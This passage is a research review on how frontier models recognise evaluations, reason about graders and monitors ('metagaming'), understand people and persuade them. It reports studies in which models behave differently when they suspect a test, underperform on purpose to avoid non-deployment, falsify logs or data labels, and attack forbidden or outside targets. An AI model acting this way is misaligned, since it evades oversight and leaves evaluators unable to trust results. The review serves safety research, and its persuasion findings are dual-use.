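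The main later figures come from three organisations. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Britain's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two sets of results. Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage in six environments, and OpenAI replayed real coding tasks with simulated tools. All the figures in the table count verbalized awareness.

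| Model | Measured by | Unit counted | Share mentioning a possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI Security Institute | Simulated research conversations | 26.5% (36.3% with reasoning) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, preview version | AI Security Institute | Simulated research conversations | 12.7% (17.1% with reasoning) |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | Samples, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
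| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Samples, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Samples, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Simulated coding sessions | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Simulated coding sessions | 9.6% |

These percentages count slightly different things. The AI Security Institute included remarks in which a model only raised the possibility of a test, and many of those models then carried on as if the situation were real. The model running the institute's tests could also rewind a conversation and try another approach, often because the model under test had become suspicious, so counting only the final version of each conversation gives lower rates. The institute recorded no such remarks from GPT-5, but it couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this result doesn't show whether GPT-5 recognised the tests.

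Anthropic's recent figures are harder to compare with these. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reports about 30% more remarks about being tested than for Opus 4.6. This is a relative increase, not the share of conversations containing such remarks. According to the page, Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model words them. A model that declines a request by calling it a test adds to the count even if it is no better at recognising tests.

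Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives an average score instead of a share of conversations. Other Claude models ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of the model, and a judge model rated each for speculation about being in a test. The average was "in line with previous models", although Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most measures of general ability. This card and OpenAI's both date from September 2026, so neither covers the later Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

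A model that often remarks during tests that it is being tested does not thereby prove that it can tell tests from real use, because it may make such remarks just as often in real use. Researchers therefore need to compare the two rates. In the real coding sessions that OpenAI replayed, 0.76% contained signs that the model suspected a test, compared with 9.6% in the simulated versions with Astra. But several models produced the real sessions, so 0.76% isn't Astra's own rate of false alarms.

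### Verbalized metagaming

OpenAI also measures a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, beyond what the task itself describes. OpenAI counts only metagaming that appears in the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning.

OpenAI describes three ways in which metagaming differs from recognising a test. First, the model need not have settled whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and some models move back and forth between these ideas within one chain of thought. Second, the model need not have considered the question at all. A model that obeys a user only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even in an ordinary conversation. Third, the model may be wrong about what the grader wants. For example, it could correctly conclude that it is in a safety test but wrongly decide that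 passing means following every instruction, however dangerous.

OpenAI found that as o3 went through reinforcement learning, it mentioned being in an alignment test more often when it was in one, but never did so on tests of ability. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. So o3 was thinking more about graders in general, without coming to see every task as a safety test.

Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. OpenAI flagged and confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The rates can't be compared directly because they come from different models and use different units.

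OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. It uses another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to judge from the chain of thought whether the reasoning appears to have led to the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in verbalized metagaming more often than GPT-5.5. Astra's rates were higher than Sol's on some tests and lower on others. In the simulated coding sessions, however, Astra's mentions of being tested were more than three times as frequent as Sol's. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether one counts suspicion of a test or reasoning about a grader.

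### Awareness that models do not put into words

Anthropic looks for unverbalized awareness with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at one word fragment into a description in ordinary language. The autoencoder can produce descriptions that nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe can only score a distinction that researchers chose in advance.

Anthropic gave the tool to a Claude model acting as an investigator, which read transcripts and looked for places where the tool's descriptions of the tested model's internal activity differed from what that model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one conversation, which simulated many months of contact, the tested model talked to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and suggesting a therapist.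 Nobody had mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its internal activity included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model briefly considered in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a role-play or a test of consistency, but only much later.

The investigation gives no rate of unverbalized awareness, because most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The descriptions also may not show that the model recognised a test. A model may represent a conversation as similar to the artificial ones it saw in training without concluding that this one is a test, much as a linear probe may respond to a prompt's layout rather than its purpose.

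### What raises the figures

General capability is the simplest explanation, and it fits the AUROC results reasonably well, but it fits the unprompted remarks much less well. How often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to how well it recognises them. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing about twice as often as the preview version of Opus 4.5, although Opus is Anthropic's larger kind of model. When the institute asked both models to pick out the tests, Opus was slightly better, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings. Haiku 4.5 tied for the lowest AUROC of the 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, but it remarked on tests so often that Anthropic left out results.

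A model that reasons for longer has more room to make such remarks. With reasoning turned on, the rates for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rose by slightly more than a third. Astra's rate rose by 9.5 percentage points when Apollo moved it from "xhigh" to maximum effort. Each comparison used the same model, so the extra reasoning must have caused the increase, but it may not have made the models better at recognising tests. In Nayan and colleagues' study of open Qwen3 models, reasoning before answering barely changed how well the models identified tests.

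Longer reasoning can't explain all of the increase in test recognition. Astra was 13.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting, although one model may reason for longer than another at that setting. OpenAI has better evidence from one test of o3, in which the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily during training while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

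That result and the rise in o3's remarks about alignment tests both point to reinforcement learning. The incentives in a scenario also mattered. When OpenAI told o3 that it was being tested and that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, the model reasoned about the test more and more over training. This reasoning did not increase significantly in another version, where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment and the model therefore had no reason to do badly on purpose. Training had evidently made o3 think about the test mainly when doing so could affect its choice.

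Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during training, excluding tasks whose instructions mentioned one. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already did so in most of the long coding tasks, and the rate then stayed roughly constant, so something earlier must have produced the habit. The model may have learned it by imitating earlier models' reasoning, which may also be how the open Olmo model learned to mention tests. In alignment tasks, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader about 5% of the time at the end of training.

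On a matched set of coding tasks, chosen because models often mentioned graders in them, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 mentioned graders at similarly high rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Fable 5.1 has since outperformed on most tests. Within this narrow range of capability, more capable models did not mention graders more often.

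How realistic a test is strongly affects how often models recognise it. Astra mentioned testing in 41.1% of samples in Apollo's environments but in 9.6% of the simulated coding sessions, which started from real tasks that OpenAI's staff had set. The AI Security Institute deliberately made its tests more realistic. Its original test software gave models suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so it built a new version that closely imitated Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. All the tested models then mentioned testing less often.

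The institute also ran ordinary coding tasks from its own staff's work through the new software. When it showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The safety-research scenarios remained easy to spot because the work in them was unusually sensitive.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, calls the effort to keep simulations realistic enough for models like Mythos "a losing battle". OpenAI's simulation is some evidence against this. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell each original coding session from Astra's simulated version, Sol was wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Sol is the older model and was suspicious much less often, so it may have missed flaws that Astra noticed. The AI Security Institute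 found that Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in another simulation, which supports the commentary's view.

Astra mentioned testing more often than Sol, even though OpenAI gave both models the same 54,218 tasks and the same simulated tools. The difference must therefore come from the models rather than from less realistic tests, and it could reflect Astra's greater capability, its different post-training or both. To separate these, a developer would have to give models of different sizes the same post-training and test them on the same tasks at the same reasoning length.

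### How far recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiment is to suppress the internal signs of awareness. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which similar interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour, including Anthropic's later work on Claude Opus 4.7. These studies show that awareness can affect results, but the size of the effect varies between models and tests.

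In o3, metagaming and bad behaviour sometimes rose and fell together. OpenAI used two tests to compare the model near the end of capability training with the version it released after alignment training. o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty in one test, and do badly on purpose to prevent an unwelcome consequence in the other.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Bad behaviour, before and after |
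|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first result looks like a success, but OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In a third test, o3 reasoned more about oversight during capability training, but its rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it started. More metagaming therefore doesn't reliably mean better or worse behaviour.

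OpenAI roughly checked whether test awareness could explain Astra's better behaviour in the simulated coding sessions. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Verbalized awareness therefore didn't explain Astra's better results, but the check couldn't rule out unverbalized awareness.

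In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often said it was in a test and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

A similar dispute concerns a test in which OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, argues that the test was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the attempts. OpenAI replies in part that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was impossible by design. If so, Astra may not have identified the trap. But the objection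 still has some force, because a model that suspects any kind of test may become more careful in general.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Using its autoencoder, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to regard its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. The AI Security Institute saw something similar when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

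Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But models can mistake real targets for fake ones. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

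## Whether stronger models understand people better

A model can understand people in at least two senses. It can infer what a particular person believes or wants, and it can predict what people will do. Researchers test inference mostly with short stories and test prediction by comparing a model's forecasts with the results of real experiments.

### False-belief questions

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model has to identify what is in the bag and what the person thinks is in it. The first question is easy because the story mentions the popcorn. To answer "chocolate" to the second, the model has to ignore the actual contents and rely on the fact that the person has seen only the label.

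The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 new theory-of-mind tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. The oldest models solved none, GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes that GPT-4's score is comparable to that of six-year-old children.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responded to an early version of this work by changing small details. In one variation, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed an original task but gave the same, now wrong, answer to the altered version. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed such stories one step at a time to find out why. Models often missed the common-sense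 inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is a failure to understand people, but it concerns what they can see rather than how beliefs work.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with human participants on a wider set of tests. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony, and the two weaker models were worse. On faux pas questions, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it, both GPT models struggled, while Llama 2 did at least as well as people. But Llama 2 may have done well only because it tended to answer that speakers were unaware, which is correct for a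 faux pas.

### A bias that grows with size

The same kind of bias complicates the evidence on model size. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on stories in which a character is mistaken and on matching stories in which the character knows the truth. Averaged over both, each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05, so ten billion more would take a model from 50% correct to about 62%. But the gain came from the stories with a mistaken character, and larger models did worse on the others.

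A model that treated every character as mistaken would score 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on true-belief stories, in which no one is mistaken. Larger models seem to have shifted partly toward this pattern, perhaps because false-belief puzzles are common in their training text and true-belief versions are rare. People show a similar but much weaker asymmetry. The steep rise in scores that Kosinski found from one model to the next is therefore less impressive than it looks, unless the models also did well on true-belief stories.

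Newer models may perform more consistently. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks. However, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, cite Ullman's paper and two others from 2026 as evidence that slight changes make models' performance inconsistent. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds and found large differences between models and persistent weaknesses in particular skills.

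How models solve these tasks is evidence about whether the ability comes with general capability. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components responded to a character's outdated belief, but also to an outdated photograph, which involves no mind, and to a similar mismatch in a task without natural language. If a model solves false-belief questions partly with machinery it needs for many other purposes, then training that improves the machinery should improve the answers, as the by-product view implies. The paper leaves open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

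### Causing beliefs instead of reporting them

Answering questions about a story is easier than using an understanding of people to get something done. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models goals such as making one character believe that an object is in a room when it is elsewhere. The model could move people and objects but could not talk to the characters, so to plant that belief it had to let the character see the object in the room, send the character out, and then move the object. Harder goals combined up to three such tasks or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

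On false-belief goals, the six models fell into three groups.

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Highest | GPT-5 |
| Middle | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Lowest | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku |

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of all the tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. The participants used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two simple tasks. The story's setting, such as a hotel or a military base, affected people's results less than any model's. The models in the lowest group are both older and smaller than the rest, so the ranking doesn't show the effect of size separately from that of training.

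Older models also did worse when they had to make one character believe something about another's belief than when they had to make a character hold a simple belief. Newer models and people found the two tasks about equally hard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of achieving a false-belief goal were about an eighth of the odds of answering questions about the same situation correctly, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both. A question-and-answer test can therefore overstate how well one model uses its understanding and be roughly accurate for another.

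### Predicting the results of experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, showed it the messages the real participants had seen, and asked how each respondent would answer. They used the difference between simulated groups as the predicted effect of each treatment. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

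The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that correlations between predicted and actual results stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results. Correlations were also high for well-known open models. They were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

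Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three treatments move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made this kind of error. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley puts its predicted effects at around twice the real ones. Someone could rely on GPT-4's ranking to choose between two messages, but not on its predicted sizes to decide whether a message is worth paying for.

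Accuracy has sometimes risen sharply from one model generation to the next. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. This is one experiment, so the size of the jump may not be typical.

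Success also depends on what the experiment is about. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an automated system on 276 field experiments in economics. The system predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, but had trouble with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Models are also worse at predicting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but 46% to 63% of the interactions. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

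*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest replications, tested whether simulated people behave like real ones in groups. GPT-4o played the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, including one on whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost. The simulated effects pointed the same way as the human ones in five of six group comparisons, but random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The group results may also have been easy to predict, because discussion had barely changed the human participants' biases. A model that got the individual result right could get the group result right by assuming that discussion made no difference.

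### How prediction varies with size

The best evidence on size comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey and experimental data. A model has to predict what share of people choose each answer. In simplified form, its score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers ÷ distance of an even split from the human answers).

Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and 20% would do nothing. A prediction of 50% would be 30 points off. A model that predicts 70% is 10 points off and scores 67, while one that predicts 40% is 40 points off and scores −33.

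Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which is closer to an even split than to the human answers. Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. With only eight models, the mathematics figure is very uncertain, but the MMLU-Pro result is what one would expect if predicting people depends largely on knowledge of the world.

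Post-training also mattered, and its effect depended on model size. At 32 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 11.5 points more than the untuned version, about three times the gain from moving up to 72 billion. Part of that difference may come from the method, since Hu and colleagues asked tuned models for percentages but read the untuned models' probabilities directly. In the OLMo 2 family, though, instruction tuning lowered the scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The simple formula for persuasion, which adds a fixed amount for training to a fixed gain for size, would therefore not fit this ability.

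Tuning helped on questions where most people agree and hurt on those where they disagree, apparently because it teaches a model to settle on one good answer. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, and Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's picture of people too rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models as participants in forecasting experiments. The larger models' forecasts were largely rational, while the smaller models, like people, expected recent values to persist for too long. A stronger model may know more about human errors, but its own answers are less likely to reproduce them.

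### Training on human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fine-tuned specifically to predict people's choices. Its training data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and added only 0.15% to the number of parameters. For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices they actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for those experiments. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments unlike those it was trained on, including logic problems.

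Model size still mattered after this training. When Binz and colleagues gave the same training to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it did well on experiments close to the training data but generalized less reliably to new ones.

Critics dispute what Centaur has learned. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about someone in an experiment continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. Both objections are serious for a theory of the mind, but they matter less to the question of influence, since someone who wants to change behaviour can use an accurate forecast even without an explanation.

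Whether specialised training beats size depends on how closely the new task resembles the training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and it outperformed GPT-4o on studies it had not seen. But on SimBench, whose questions are much more varied, Centaur scored 8.5 after training on millions of laboratory choices, while the same Llama model with ordinary instruction tuning scored 16.6.

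*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, December 2026) reports a more serious failure. It compared models' predictions with the results of two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana, where official records showed who was vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. After training on related studies, four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but it may have seen the published result.

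The researchers then trained the open models on data from a fifth of the participants in each experiment. The models predicted vaccination rates well after this training, but they had copied the sample, including its chance differences. The payment appeared to add only 1.6 points in that fifth, and the models trained only on that fifth predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Their typical error across the Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast that no treatment would work.

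That last comparison is weak evidence either way, because the effects were too small for the experiment to distinguish a good forecaster from a useless one. Small effects don't explain the models' wild guesses before this training as easily. Survey experiments measure what people say after reading a text, and models are trained on a great deal of what people say. Predicting whether cash will get someone to a clinic is a different problem, and neither larger size nor related training made these models reliable at it.

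### Does understanding people make a model more persuasive?

Very few studies measure social understanding and persuasion in the same model. Moore and colleagues measured both in the April 2025 version of o3. In their games, a persuader who knew everything about three policies had to get a listener who lacked some of the facts to choose a particular one. In one game, the persuader wants policy A and the listener prefers C. The listener values both fast AI development and safety, so the persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the listener will choose B. To succeed, the persuader must therefore choose which facts to tell a particular listener and which to withhold.

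The persuader could sometimes see what the listener knew and valued, and otherwise had to ask. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing, and responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people with assigned values played the listener.

| Persuader | Program, views shown | Program, views hidden | Person, views hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
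| o3 | 65% | 6% | 51% |
| Human | 22% | 29% | 34% |

When o3 had to find out what the program wanted, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts. Yet it did well with human listeners, and in a third experiment, where the listeners held their own views, it again changed minds more than human persuaders did. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the listener's views. The 51% and 34% come from fewer than 50 conversations each, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

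Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade without planning around the other person's mind, for example through rhetoric. Their evidence shows that o3 could persuade people without doing well on the hard version of the task. But o3 may still have used what it understood about people. They volunteer their opinions, which the program in the task did not, so being bad at asking questions matters much less with them. o3's failure on the hard version may also reflect poor planning over several steps, which newer models may have overcome. Results from a single model also can't show whether understanding and persuasion improve together.

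Prediction is more directly connected to persuasion. In the 2025 British experiments, the reward model that chose a persuader's replies predicted how people would respond. It did not need an account of what the listener believed or why. Tailoring messages to individuals has only a small effect in such experiments, which also suggests that knowing what persuades people in general helps more than understanding one person in detail.

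The same method works for harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing collection. Safeguards that block only the writing would therefore not prevent this use.

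## Whether larger models persuade better

The best evidence on whether larger models are more persuasive comes from two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the Oxford Internet Institute. Participants read one short message in the first set and talked with a model in the second.

### One message at a time

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 24 models to argue for ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each position, 720 in all. The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 American adults. Most read one of these messages, a few read one written by a person, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

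The sample included 22 open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of following general instructions, so that effects of post-training would not be mistaken for effects of size. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as their developers had released them.

In a pilot with 2,325 people, the researchers compared four versions of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Three were post-trained on different public datasets, and Meta post-trained the fourth. Their persuasiveness did not differ significantly. Ordinary post-training may therefore matter little to how persuasive a short message is, although a pilot of this size could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

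A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 pp. The effect rose by 1.26 pp for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. To convert this to a tenfold increase, one multiplies by the natural logarithm of 10:

1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 pp.

Doubling a model's size would add about 0.9 percentage points to its persuasive effect. The gain was larger for privatising veterans' healthcare, where messages changed people's views a lot, than for ending affirmative action, where they had little effect.

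Hackenburg and colleagues called this pattern a "log scaling law" in their 2024 preprint. The published version drops the phrase and compares five curves. The best overall was an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis, which rises slowly among the smallest models, then steeply, then levels off. The researchers tested the curves by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The S-shaped curve was off by 1.40 points on average and the straight logarithmic line by 1.47, so the data only slightly favour a ceiling over a line that keeps rising.

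Comparisons between individual models are another reason to suspect a ceiling. If the straight line held, a model with 300 billion parameters would beat one with 7 billion by about 4.7 percentage points. The researchers assumed that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had at least 300 billion parameters, but neither was significantly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 7 billion.

### Why larger models wrote better messages

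The researchers looked for features of the messages that could explain why larger models were more persuasive. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict how persuasive a model was. A simpler three-point score was a reliable predictor. It gave each message one point for being mostly correct English, one for being on the assigned topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no persuasive effect, and effects rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

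Larger models scored higher on task completion, which measures whether a message is coherent, stays on topic and argues for the assigned side. When the researchers adjusted for this, in effect comparing models that did the basic task equally well, the association between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from making fewer of these basic mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect task completion scores, so they could not improve on this measure.

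Hackenburg and colleagues warn against reading too much into this analysis, which they had not planned in advance. They did not randomly assign task completion, which may correlate with a quality they did not measure. Task completion also rises so closely with model size that few large models in the data failed at the task and few tiny ones succeeded, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Size could still have a small effect even though that effect is no longer statistically significant.

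### Conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues published the conversation experiments in *Science* in December 2025. They used 19 models and 707 British political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 people. Conversations were more persuasive than messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it 3.6 points more.

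To measure the effect of size, the researchers again gave open models identical post-training, this time on 100,000 general conversations. They also tested models post-trained by their developers. They estimated how much the persuasive effect rises when effective compute increases tenfold.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
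| Identical chat training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the best single estimate of how scale affects persuasion, because post-training is the same throughout. The individual results from the first experiment show where the gains came from.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Effective compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
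|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.24 |
| | 1.8 | 26 | 1.68 |
| | 4 | 58 | 3.07 |
| | 7 | 168 | 5.44 |
| | 14 | 336 | 4.89 |
| | 32 | 768 | 7.35 |
| | 72 | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 720 | 5.24 |
| | 70 | 6,300 | 7.95 |
| | 405 | 36,450 | 8.70 |

Gaps of less than about 1.5 pp between two of these models could be due to chance. The rise from the smallest Qwen models to the middle ones and the 2.7 pp rise from the 8-billion to the 70-billion Llama are both much larger. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added only 0.75 pp, with nearly six times the compute. That gain is compatible with a steady rise of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, but also with no further gain.

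The researchers fitted both a straight line and a flexible curve to test whether the trend bends. For the identically trained models, the curve predicted held-out results somewhat better, by 1.9 times the standard error of the difference. They judged this evidence too weak to prefer the curve and kept the line. Persuasion in conversation may also be levelling off, but ten or so models are too few to show it clearly.

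### Why developers' own models cannot isolate size

The estimate of 0.32 pp for developers' own models doesn't establish that scale stops mattering among the best models, because its interval includes both zero and the 1.83 pp found with identical training. A direct comparison suggests that the two slopes differ by 1.39 pp (interval 0.11 to 2.72), but doesn't show why.

One likely reason is that these models differ in much more than size. The researchers tested two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 that had the same pre-training. The version with the researchers' own chat training moved opinion by 6.26 pp, and the version with Alibaba's moved it by 8.68 pp. On the trend for identically trained models, a gain that large would take about twenty times the compute. If developers give their smaller or newer models better post-training, a plot of persuasion against compute will look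 flat even if size helps.

xAI's Grok-3 had about twelve times the estimated compute of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o but was 2.7 percentage points less persuasive. The difference can't be attributed to compute alone, because xAI and OpenAI train their models differently and publish little about how.

Another possible reason is that developers' models are all towards the upper end of the range. If the true curve flattens there, their slope would be smaller even with identical training. The experiments cannot separate this effect from that of differences in post-training.

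### Training a model to persuade

The general chat training did not aim at persuasion. In the second experiment, the researchers tried two methods that did.

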